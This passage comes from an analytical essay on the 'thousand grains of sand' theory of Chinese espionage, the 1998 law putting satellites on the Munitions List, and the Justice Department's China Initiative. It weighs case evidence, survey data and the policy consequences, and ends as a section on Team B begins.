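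Prosecuting them was even harder. In Frontline's *China is different*, T. Van Magers, a retired FBI agent, recalled a suspect who met a contact while his children watched television in the same room, which no jury would find sinister. The beach story gave the FBI an explanation for its few convictions other than its own performance.

In November 1988 the Los Angeles Times published a long article in which Harry Godfrey, the FBI's counterintelligence chief in the city, told the story. A journalist and naturalised citizen protested in a letter, printed as *Espionage Activities of Chinese, Soviets Increase in California* (1988), that the FBI was using the press to make up for cases it could not prosecute.

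Nicholas Eftimiades, then a China specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, published a book on Chinese spying in 1994. Agence France-Presse (1994) quoted his judgement that China's espionage was "more pervasive" than any other country's. An angry rebuttal from the Chinese-American community, *Paranoia about Chinese "spies"*, identified the 1988 article as a major source for the book and for a CBS report that drew on the book. In testimony in *1998 Congressional Hearings* (1998), Eftimiades again quoted Godfrey on individuals who each collected "one small part one time". A reader who saw the idea in a newspaper, a book and a congressional hearing might have counted three sources, but all three relied on the same FBI official.

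By 2004 the idea had entered official guidance. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *Intelligence Threat Handbook*, written for people who protect government secrets, said that Chinese intelligence preferred to collect a little information from each of many agents, an approach it called "actuarial intelligence". It estimated that 98% of recruitment efforts by the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, targeted Chinese Americans, who made up about 1% of the population.

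In 2005 the FBI arrested Chi Mak, an engineer at a California defence firm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy case patterns the Chinese style of espionage* drew on the handbook and described China as relying on "a multitude of relative amateurs". But agents had recovered torn-up lists of wanted technologies from Mak's rubbish, including torpedoes and aircraft-carrier electronics. Moore considered such close direction an exception, since he normally saw a source "making it up as he goes along". By 2007 the phrase "thousand grains of sand" was being wrongly attributed to the Chinese themselves, as in StrategyPage's *FBI Advertises For Chinese Informants* (2007).

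### Chin, Kuo and Shriver

Mattis (2016), a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, answered the theory in *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States*, his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He used the cases of three well-documented spies as evidence.

Larry Wu-Tai Chin began working for Chinese intelligence before the People's Republic existed, while he was employed at the American mission in Nanjing. He later interpreted at interrogations of Chinese prisoners in the Korean War and translated for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a part of the CIA that monitored foreign media. He smuggled documents out overnight and photographed them. When he had material to deliver, he mailed a letter to an address in Hong Kong to call a meeting with a courier in Canada at a prearranged time. He did this for more than 30 years, until a defector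 from the MSS exposed him in 1985.

Estimates of Chin's pay range from about $10,000 a year to more than $1 million in total. The handbook that described China's appeals to sentiment also called him a frequent gambler "motivated by money". Geer told his beach story two years after Chin's arrest.

Kuo Tai-Shen, a naturalised citizen who sold furniture in Louisiana, had no access to American secrets. Chinese military intelligence recruited him while he was on a business trip in the 1990s and encouraged him to find people who had access. He recruited James Fondren, a retired officer who later returned to work for the US Pacific Command, and Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon official who handled arms sales. Bergersen believed that Kuo was working for Taiwan. Kuo's handlers gave him a courier and tried to teach him to communicate discreetly by email.

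Glenn Duffie Shriver, a recent American graduate living in China, entered an essay contest on US-China relations that Chinese intelligence officers had set up to find promising young people. They paid him $70,000 to seek a US government job. He failed the foreign service exam twice, then applied to the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010.

These three cases are enough to refute the claims that China does not pay its spies or use ordinary techniques. Chin's signal letters, photographs and courier would have been familiar to any KGB officer. China also paid at least $110,000 to Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who supplied it with a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile. Japan blamed the suicide of a code clerk at its Shanghai consulate on Chinese blackmail. Mattis concluded from interviews with sources and foreign intelligence services that Chinese officers would make an offer within one to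 three meetings, with cash on the spot.

Godfrey responded to the evidence about money by arguing that China paid more subtly than the Soviets, through "legitimate business opportunities". Some sources may have received their reward that way. But as Chinese-American critics of the 1988 article later pointed out, this argument would make anyone who does business with China count as a paid spy.

Some of the FBI's observations about Chinese technique were accurate. When Mattis testified in 2016, he knew of no recorded case of China using a dead drop. Chinese officers preferred to meet their agents inside China, where foreign police could not watch, and had only recently begun to recruit abroad. Mattis did not consider them especially skilled. Political purges, especially the Cultural Revolution, had removed many officers who knew how to handle foreign sources.

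His account also explains why a professional service could look amateurish to the FBI. Kuo was a "principal agent", someone an intelligence service uses to find and run other spies. In the United States the FBI saw a furniture salesman clumsily cultivating officials. It could learn about the officers who directed him from China only if he chose to talk about them after his arrest.

### Who China recruits

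Shriver, Fondren and Bergersen were not of Chinese descent. Neither was Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom a Chinese recruiter contacted on LinkedIn in 2017. At the time, he was $230,000 in debt and behind on his mortgage, according to Nextgov's *China's Spies Are on the Offensive* (2019). Security officers who look mainly for Chinese names would tend to overlook all four.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Best Practices to Protect Privacy, Civil Liberties, and Civil Rights of Americans* (2022) gives the intelligence agencies' joint assessment that neither race nor ethnicity is China's primary criterion in recruiting. China looks instead for access to useful information, susceptibility to recruitment, willingness to cooperate, and ease of contact, for example through travel to China. Congress had asked for the report out of concern about discrimination, so the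 agencies had reason to stress this point. Still, their emphasis on ease of contact is close to what Moore said in 1999.

Many of China's known espionage successes have involved ethnic Chinese. Mattis attributes this to the limitations of Chinese intelligence officers. They have spent their lives inside China, with little exposure to foreigners, and find it easier to approach someone who shares their language. The services also spend much of their effort on Taiwan and on monitoring Chinese communities abroad, to protect the Communist Party's own security.

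The idea was disputed even within the government. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's intelligence director from 1994 to 1999, told Frontline that Moore's picture of an adversary interested only in ethnic Chinese was "far too narrow". Laboratory staff in general, not only those of Chinese descent, had described approaches from China.

Ancestry is also a poor screening tool because spies are rare. The Cato Institute (2021) counted identified spies for all countries, not only China, between 1990 and 2019. Each year, about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was identified as having committed an espionage-related crime, compared with about 1 in 13.1 million native-born Americans. The foreign-born rate is about six times higher, but an investigator picking foreign-born residents at random would still have to check millions to find one offender. Undetected spies would raise both rates,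 but they would have to outnumber known spies by many thousands to one for birthplace alone to be a useful clue.

### "Intelligence" and "information"

The claim about the Chinese language appears in reference works. I. C. Smith, a former FBI agent, and the historian Nigel West wrote that common Chinese usage has "no real distinction" between "intelligence" and "information". Smith also told the commission that China often did "little specific targeting". If Chinese officers could not tell intelligence from information, they might well gather everything.

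Mattis replied with a definition from Tsien (Mattis uses the modern spelling, Qian Xuesen), the rocket scientist whom the United States had allowed to leave in 1955. In China, Tsien also helped to organise the collection of foreign scientific knowledge. He defined intelligence as the knowledge needed to solve a specific problem and stressed that it had to be timely and relevant. Chinese military publications use similar definitions. Officers who define intelligence this way have a reason to ask for specific information, as whoever wrote Chi Mak's lists did.

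Van Magers did see Chinese officials send home newspaper opinion and Washington gossip as highly classified reports. Those reports are evidence of what Beijing found useful, or of how little its diplomats could get, but they do not show that the officials had no concept of intelligence. The United States also collected open information, and Chin worked in one of the offices that collected it.

### Two systems mistaken for one

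The claim that amateurs do most of the collecting is harder to judge because it is partly true. Mattis mainly criticizes the theory for treating two different activities as one.

China's professional intelligence services, chiefly the MSS and the army's intelligence department, recruit officials, monitor dissidents and seek political and military secrets. A separate system employs librarians and information specialists to acquire foreign science. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China catalogues foreign publications and prepares briefings for researchers on request. Both activities are legal. Some people inside the system credit foreign information with cutting research costs by 40 to 50% and research time by 60 to 70%. These figures are hard to check, and the people who give them have an interest in the system's reputation.

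Alongside these, engineers, companies and research institutes take technology for their own purposes. Mattis calls such collectors "intelligence amateurs, but subject matter experts". They know which component they need and why. He argues that Beijing has created a market for theft by protecting and rewarding people who bring home technology in fields it considers strategic. Jin Hanjuan, a Motorola employee, tried to leave the United States with company files. She could have used them to start a business or impress a Chinese employer, so she had a motive to take them without anyone sending her.

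The Cox Committee, a congressional inquiry into nuclear leaks, warned in the 1990s against assuming that the MSS ran every secret operation. The 2004 handbook explained that factories and institutes usually planned their own collection of technology. But in the beach story, a single "China" sends the bathers and assembles the grains. That picture makes a student who copies a design for a future employer look like part of the same operation as Chin.

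The distinction affects what a defender should do. Surveillance of Chinese intelligence officers will not catch an engineer who acts for himself. His employer might stop him by limiting which files he can open or by noticing a large download in his last week at work. Security vetting that looks for secret foreign contacts is better suited to finding someone like Fondren.

### What the theory's defenders get right

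People outside China's intelligence services collect extensively. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by former intelligence analyst Darren Tromblay for ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, describes a "whole of society" effort by companies, universities, students and intelligence agencies. For example, two engineers who had studied together in California planned to take wireless filter technology from their American employers to China. Tianjin University joined the plan and advised them to set up a shell company in the Cayman Islands to hide the technology's origin.

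Tromblay nonetheless concludes that such cases "at least partially debunk" the grains of sand theory, because the collectors seem to have had specific targets. In 1991 senior Chinese officials praised Walter Liew, a businessman in the United States, at a banquet. He later received a list of "key task[s]" that included a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. DuPont had invented the process and kept it secret. Liew hired former DuPont employees, obtained the company's designs and signed a $17.8 million contract with a Chinese state-owned company.

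Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and then Boeing, fits the theory better on motive. He wrote to a Chinese institute in 1979 to offer his services out of national pride. After that, state aviation companies asked him for help with particular problems and suggested cover stories for his travel. When the FBI searched his house in 2006, it found more than 250,000 pages from defence contractors, far more than the theory expects one person to collect.

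Tromblay goes further and treats clusters of theft in the same field as a sign of coordination. He points to three cases involving Apple's self-driving car project, a field that matched Beijing's industrial plans. This evidence is weaker because the plans are public and cover ten broad sectors, so an ambitious engineer can read them as easily as an intelligence officer can. At least two of the Apple engineers were moving to competing car projects and had an obvious reason to bring files. The market for stolen technology that Mattis describes would produce the same clusters without a coordinator.

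The theory also barely covers hacking, which can steal large amounts of data without large numbers of people. In 2006, Chinese hackers took 10 to 20 terabytes from an unclassified Pentagon network, according to a list compiled by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### What the case surveys count

CSIS has collected public reports of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. An older version, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, covers 152 incidents, and the current one covers 224. The percentages apply to incidents in which CSIS could identify the actor and the aim.

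| | Older version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 152 | 224 |
| Chinese military or government employees | 45% | 49% |
| Private Chinese citizens | 30% | 41% |
| Non-Chinese actors, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials | 33% | 10% |
| Sought military technology | 38% | 29% |
| Sought commercial technology | 48% | 54% |

In the current version, 46% of incidents involved hacking, usually by groups linked to the Chinese state. CSIS concludes that nationality helps predict espionage but ethnicity does not, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. When China recruits agents by traditional methods, it usually uses sex or money.

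The share of non-Chinese actors fell from 33% to 10% between versions, while the list grew by 72 incidents. Unless the older figure covers fewer than half of the older list's 152 incidents, the number of non-Chinese actors must have fallen too. Adding cases can't lower that number, so the compilers probably changed how they classified some incidents. The older percentages add up to 108, which suggests that some incidents were in more than one group.

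The survey leaves out smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property. Most of those lawsuits probably involve businesses and employees, so including them would make private collectors look far more important.

Eftimiades, whose 1994 book helped spread the idea of pervasive Chinese spying, has since built a collection of cases. According to The Bureau, he attributes about half of them to the MSS and almost 30% to the Chinese military, so professional services are behind about four in five. State-owned companies, universities, front companies and "non-traditional" collectors account for the rest. He still stresses how widely Beijing draws on business people, universities and Chinese communities abroad.

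Neither collection can show how undetected spies work. Moore would expect casual collectors to leave no trace, so the files would contain too many professionals. Mattis thinks the known cases are a small share of the total and may not include the most sophisticated operations, in which case the files contain too few professionals.

The effect can be large. Suppose the files contain 80 people who worked for an intelligence service for every 20 who acted alone. If investigators are ten times as likely to catch the professionals, the lone collectors actually outnumber them by five to two. If investigators are instead twice as likely to catch the lone collectors, the true split is nearly 90 to 10 in favour of the professionals, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

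A fall in detected cases is just as ambiguous. The security firm FireEye counted 60 Chinese intrusions into company networks a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten a month by mid-2016, after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to limit commercial hacking. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations cautioned that the hackers might have become stealthier. CSIS's own count rose again within a year.

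Evidence that does not depend on ordinary police work is more useful here. A defector exposed Chin after American security had missed him for decades, so the methods that produced the grains-of-sand theory failed to detect at least one professional spy. Mattis also uses Chinese professional literature and histories of the intelligence services, which do not depend on who got caught. These sources show that China has long had trained officers and a concept of targeted intelligence, but not what share of the technology China steals those officers collect.

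### Where the story survives

The theory's claims about payment, ordinary tradecraft and language do not hold as general rules, but a narrower account of mass collection does. In that account, many engineers, students and companies take technology they have chosen for a purpose, often without instructions from a spy. The original theory still has an audience.

Matthew Brazil's *A Better Debate is Needed about Beijing's Espionage* found the "thousand grains of sand" theory in a 2018 New York Times opinion article and a 2020 Washington Examiner report. Brazil and Mattis wrote a book on Chinese intelligence, which Axios' *New book unveils China's formidable spy agencies* presented as a rebuttal of the theory. Brazil accepts that China, unlike other countries, steals technology for state-owned companies as well as for the military. But he objects to suspecting ordinary Chinese people on that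 basis, and cites a report that President Trump told business leaders in 2018 that "almost every" Chinese student in the country was a spy. The Justice Department began its China Initiative against technology theft that same year.

Both pictures of Chinese espionage are still in use. ProPublica introduced an investigation of Chinese operations in America by saying that the analogy "lives on", though updated. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) circulated a description of engineers, academics and students as "non-traditional collectors" who often become "unwitting tools" of Chinese intelligence. Two months later, American counterintelligence officials warned of a much more conventional method. Chinese recruiters were approaching current and former government employees with flattery and sham job offers, as Nextgov's *China is trying to recruit current and former feds, intelligence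 document warns* (2025) reported. The Washington Times (2025) described the next step, in which recruiters pay for harmless reports and then demand ones that use sensitive information. Fondren, too, had begun by writing policy assessments for Kuo as a private consultant.

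## How a threat model becomes a rule: satellite controls and the China Initiative

In October 1998 the United States passed a law that treated every American commercial satellite as a weapon for export purposes, and the rule lasted until 2014. In 2018 the Justice Department set up the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute Chinese theft of technology, and closed it less than three and a half years later. Both measures followed real offences, and both drew on the idea, made familiar by the grains-of-sand theory, that China collects technology through almost every contact with Americans.

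### Three lost satellites

In 1988, when the Challenger disaster had left the United States short of launch capacity, President Reagan allowed American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. Price was another attraction. By the late 1990s an American launch cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published by Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999).

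The policy was risky because China derived its Long March space rockets from its ICBMs. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reproduces a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology used in space rockets and ICBMs. Six were the same, including engines and propellants. Four were similar, including guidance, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

Failed launches of Chinese rockets destroyed American-built satellites in December 1992, January 1995 and February 1996. Hughes, which had made the first two, concluded that high winds had damaged the fairing, the nose cone that covers the satellite during launch. After the 1992 failure Chinese engineers added rivets instead of making the structural changes Hughes suggested, and in 1995 the fairing failed in the same way. Hughes gave its 1995 analysis to the Chinese after one Commerce Department official cleared it without consulting the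 State Department or the Pentagon.

Space Systems/Loral had made the third satellite. Insurers would not cover another launch without an outside review, so a committee chaired by a Loral employee met in California and Beijing. Chinese engineers had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The committee doubted this and suggested another part, and on 10 May 1996 it faxed its preliminary report to China before any American official had reviewed it. About ten days later the Chinese began to investigate the part the committee had suggested, and in October they confirmed that it had failed.

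Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that such help could aid missile development. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations without prosecuting Loral or Hughes.

American officials disagreed about the damage. A Pentagon office concluded in 1997 that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security, while CIA analysts found no "proliferation concerns". Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally, not by any quantum leaps and bounds". China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, which suggests the advice helped, but three public failures would have pushed the Chinese to improve their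 quality control even without the advice.

### The law came before the report

Later accounts often link the satellite law to the Cox Report, the findings of a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox. The committee was still at work when the law passed:

- **April 1998:** The New York Times reported a criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes.
- **18 June 1998:** The House voted to create the committee, as the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* records.
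- **September 1998:** Members attached satellite provisions to the annual defence bill.
- **17 October 1998:** President Clinton signed the bill.
- **30 December 1998:** The committee unanimously approved its classified report.
- **15 March 1999:** Satellites moved to the arms-export rules.
- **25 May 1999:** The committee published a declassified version.

Lewis Franklin, a retired missile-intelligence expert who wrote the Stanford critique's chapter on satellites, noted that no committee held hearings on the provisions and that neither chamber debated them separately. The public report praised the law for taking "important steps". The committee's inquiry probably helped the provisions pass, but its findings were not finished in time to do so.

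The problem had also partly changed by the time Congress passed the law. The law reversed President Clinton's March 1996 decision to give the Commerce Department control of all commercial satellites, but that decision took full effect only that October, after the three failed launches and the unlicensed investigations. Critics of Commerce still had a case. Commerce had licensed some satellites since 1992, as The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* explains, and three launches in 1995 and 1996 went ahead without Pentagon monitors because only State Department licences required them. But the Pentagon had begun to require monitors for Commerce-licensed satellites too, almost two years before Congress acted.

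### What the wording did

*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moves "all satellites and related items" from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to the Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms. The move applies despite any other provision of law. Related items include satellite fuel, test equipment and replacement parts.

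Several neighbouring provisions name China, but this one covers exports to every country, so a satellite sold to Canada became an arms export. Section 1514 exempts launches in NATO countries and other major allies, but only from its own requirements for Pentagon monitors and special security plans. Franklin blamed the State Department for ignoring an exception that Congress had made for allies, but the department's reading fits the text.

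According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, Commerce weighed economic interests as well as security when judging exports and had 90 days to act. State mainly considered security and foreign policy, and had fewer staff for the work and no deadline. State's officials could get into trouble for approving a dangerous export but were not responsible for lost sales.

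The law also let the State Department keep all the registration fees it collected from arms exporters, where the limit had been $700,000. It required the Pentagon to recruit and train a permanent staff of launch monitors, and exporters to pay for the monitoring.

In *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, Clinton (1998) said he was "strongly opposed" to the transfer and urged Congress to stop it before March. He signed the bill because it also authorised the year's military spending.

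### The Cox Report and its critics

The House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999) made claims that went far beyond the satellite cases that had prompted it. The committee said that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads and on the neutron bomb, which would give it design information "on a par with our own". It judged that China would use this information in its next generation of mobile missiles and that Chinese spies were "almost certainly" still in the weapons laboratories. On satellites, it found that Hughes and Loral had knowingly acted without the required licences and had made Chinese rockets more reliable.

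The strongest public evidence on warheads was the secret Chinese document on the W88 that had led investigators to Wen Ho Lee. By mid-1996 the CIA had concluded the person who supplied it was working for Chinese intelligence, but its analysts still thought the American information in it was genuine.

Johnston and colleagues accepted that China spied and that American engineers may have helped it solve its launch problems sooner. They disputed how much the committee could infer from these facts. The public report did not show where the W88 information had leaked from, or how much China had worked out for itself. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that stolen designs and computer codes would not let China field a new warhead without nuclear tests. Franklin thought the guidance unit was poorly suited to a road-mobile missile, which has to withstand more shock and greater acceleration than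 a space rocket.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a China scholar, criticised the committee's picture of the Chinese government. He found that a slogan known as the "Sixteen Character policy" referred to arms factories that were starting to make civilian goods, which produced about 5% of China's industrial output. The committee had taken the slogan to mean that China's whole civilian economy served the military.

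On launch-site security, the committee found "no witness to confirm" a transfer of controlled technology, but added that nobody could infer from this that none had occurred. That is logically correct, though it also meant that no number of launches without evidence of a transfer could count against the suspicion.

The critics had limitations too. They saw only the declassified version, and the committee said officials had removed important facts from it. Marco Di Capua, who defended the laboratories' exchanges with China, worked at one of the laboratories the committee accused of poor security, and the volume's editor had once directed that laboratory. All nine committee members, five Republicans and four Democrats, had approved the report. One of those Democrats, Spratt, still urged caution in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, recalling that an early rumour about compromised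 American encryption had proved unfounded.

The committee also said that by 2015 China could deploy up to 100 ICBMs carrying as many as 1,000 thermonuclear warheads. In 2015 the Pentagon counted 50 to 60 Chinese ICBMs, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated that China had about 260 nuclear warheads of all kinds. Because the committee had said "could", the shortfall does not strictly prove it wrong, as with the missile estimate of 1958. China's arsenal later grew quickly, to more than 600 warheads by 2024, according to the Pentagon.

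### What happened to satellite sales

American satellite exports fell by 40%, from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999, according to the Census Bureau. Estimates of the American share of world satellite manufacturing start at different levels, but each shows a fall of more than 20 percentage points.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite industry figures | 73% (1998) | 52% (1999–2000) |
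| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) |
| Air Force and Commerce Department survey | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |

The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* describes customers that American satellite makers lost. In 2003, Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. The French company Alcatel began offering satellites "free" of the American arms export rules, known as ITAR, and doubled its market share between 1998 and 2004.

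The same article estimates that American manufacturers lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion in sales from 1999, including $1.5 billion to $3 billion in Chinese orders. Separate sanctions also restricted sales to China. After Tiananmen, each satellite export there needed a presidential waiver, and the last one came in 1998. Without the Chinese orders, the estimated loss from the arms rules is $1 billion to $3 billion.

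Hoffner argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (CSIS, 2020) that reformers blamed the rules for too much. The telecommunications industry crashed in 2001, and several satellite operators went bankrupt. Europe and China were already investing in their own space industries. By 2013, while the arms rules still applied, the American share had risen to 69%. Some of Alcatel's "ITAR-free" satellites contained American parts that suppliers had exported without the required licences.

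The timing complicates both accounts. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, usually two or three years after the order. The export fall in 1999 therefore came too soon to reflect customers who had gone elsewhere, though slow licences could have delayed deliveries. Revenue in 2002 came largely from orders placed around 1999 and 2000, after the law but before the worst of the crash. The crash better explains the weak years that followed. The recovery by 2013 shows that the rules did not permanently ruin the industry, but not how much the industry would have sold without them.

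Companies estimated smaller losses than the fall in market share might suggest. In the Air Force survey, they attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to licensing problems, equal to 17% of American foreign space sales but about 1% of total space revenue. These companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame lost sales on licensing. A later survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security found that many companies did not understand the rules, which may have led some to avoid exports the government would have allowed.

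Universities had played no part in the launch failures, but the law covered their research satellites too. To discuss an instrument with a European partner, a university first had to register as a munitions contractor and obtain a licence. In 1999 Stanford withdrew from an international project to avoid these requirements, while the University of California, Berkeley, began to register. Monitoring could cost more than a small project's budget.

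Nobody appears to have measured the security benefit as carefully. Chinese satellite operators bought European and Israeli satellites instead, and China developed its own communications satellite, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. Hoffner suggests that researchers should still find out how much the controls slowed China's space programme.

### Why the reversal took about fifteen years

A president can usually move goods off the Munitions List without asking Congress. FlightGlobal noted that satellites were an exception, because Congress had put them on the list by statute. Clinton, who had moved them to the Commerce Department by his own decision in 1996, could not do so again. House members proposed changes in 1999 and 2000, but none became law.

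Reform gained momentum after 2009, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates backed a review of all export controls. As head of the Pentagon, he could argue that the rules harmed security by weakening the companies that also built military satellites. Budget pressure also helped. Hoffner points out that military space budgets were falling and the government wanted commercial sales to support the industry.

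Congress asked for a formal risk assessment in the defence act for 2010. The Departments of Defense and State delivered their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* in April 2012, 13 years after the rule took effect, and it cost the Pentagon about $876,000. It concluded that most communications satellites, and remote-sensing satellites below certain performance limits, contained nothing unique to the United States and were not critical to national security (SpacePolicyOnline, *Satellite Industry Applauds DOD's Sec. 1248 Report on Satellite Export Controls*). The departments still could not act on their own advice until Congress passed another law (Propst and Curran, *Commercial Satellites*, 2012).

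On 2 January 2013 President Obama signed a defence act that repealed the 1998 provision, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. LexBlog reported that the act required him to complete a review by several agencies and certify that any change served national security. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014.

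Congress kept the ban on sales to China. Hoffner thinks this made reform possible, because members could relax the rules for Canada and France without appearing to relax them for Beijing. A similar distinction in 1998 would have spared most of the customers who later bought elsewhere. Until the reform, manufacturers, universities and foreign buyers bore most of the burden. Members of Congress risked very little by leaving the rule alone, but could be blamed for the next leak if they proposed loosening it.

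### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. He told prosecutors to prioritize trade-secret cases and develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors" in universities and laboratories. The Justice Department said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China.

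Those figures came from cases that prosecutors had chosen to bring, so they partly reflected where investigators had looked. The crime of economic espionage also requires an intended benefit to a foreign government, and prosecutors rarely charge it. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a lawyer, studied a wider sample in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), written for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. It covered 276 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020, including those accused of ordinary trade-secret theft. Prosecutors alleged a benefit to Chinese companies or individuals in 42% of cases, and to American ones in 46%.

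Some of the initiative's cases fitted its premise well. Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, recruited experts from aviation companies, including GE Aviation, by inviting them to China to give talks. American agents lured him to Belgium, which extradited him, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. But agents had caught him before Sessions announced the initiative, so the FBI had not needed it to find him.

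Prosecutors usually charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding from American grant agencies, not with stealing anything. In December 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who was not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about his paid work for a Chinese university.

Other prosecutions failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, spent more than a year under house arrest. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information about him, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021 after the jury deadlocked. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022 because Department of Energy officials said their grant forms had not required the disclosures he was accused of omitting. In 2024, an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas.

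The department published no full list of its cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled one. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021) lists 77 cases with 148 defendants. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then.

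The last two figures don't settle whether the programme was fair. Some defendants were still awaiting trial, and others were hackers or officials in China, beyond the reach of American courts. A programme aimed at the Chinese state will also charge many Chinese citizens. Kim's evidence on unequal treatment is more direct. The Justice Department issued press releases about 80% of defendants with Asian names and 51% of those with Western names. He also estimated that as many as one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been innocent, because they were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime. This is an upper limit, since prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people when the evidence is weak or secret.

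### The effect on scientists

Many scientists who never faced charges changed their plans. For *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying. Worried scientists had more reason to answer the survey, so these percentages may be too high.

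The researchers also used the addresses on scientific papers to track who left the United States. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. The initiative can't account for the whole increase, because it overlapped with the pandemic, growth in China's research budgets and anti-Asian violence. But if fear of prosecution drove even some of these scientists away, the initiative sent China the expertise it was meant to protect, much as the United States did when it let Tsien go.

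A separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, allows a better comparison. From 2018 the NIH asked universities to investigate scientists with undisclosed foreign ties, and more than 100 of them lost their jobs. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia et al., 2022) compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators elsewhere. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when measured by citations. Both groups worked through the pandemic, so it alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

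### Ending it and bringing it back

Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. He said his review had found no decisions based on bias, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" of a lower standard for people with ties to China. He replaced it with a strategy covering several hostile states, including Russia and Iran. He needed no vote in Congress because Sessions had created the initiative without one.

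The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected to the closure. Its *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), a policy plan for the next Republican president, blamed the decision on worries about appearances. Olsen's finding about bias gives this argument some support. Defenders of the initiative also point out that a name and a country focus help prosecutors across the United States share expertise and recognise a pattern. The failed academic cases are harder to defend on those grounds, since a prosecutor who knew more about grant forms might not have charged Chen.

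The FBI's work on China did not depend on the initiative. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, and it continued to investigate after the initiative ended in 2022.

Supporters in Congress have since tried to give the programme a firmer basis. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee called for the China Initiative's return in its report on the department's 2026 budget. An instruction in a budget report is weaker than a statute and needs renewing each year. A law like the 2024 bill would be much harder to undo, because an attorney general who found the same problems as Olsen would have to ask Congress to repeal it.

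## Why contrary evidence often fails to correct a threat model

Analysts often keep a threat model after the evidence turns against it. Some treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, or interpret each new report in light of what they already believe. False claims continue to shape opinion after their sources withdraw them, and officials may have more to fear from missing a threat than from imagining one.

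### Team B and the undetected submarine hunters

In 1976 George Bush, then the CIA's director, let a group of outsiders study the secret data behind the US intelligence agencies' main estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B. It had at most twelve weeks to see whether the data supported a more alarming conclusion. Its report, which the CIA later released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers picked members who took "a more somber view" of the threat than the agencies did.

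Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The charge had some merit, as the forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb had shown.

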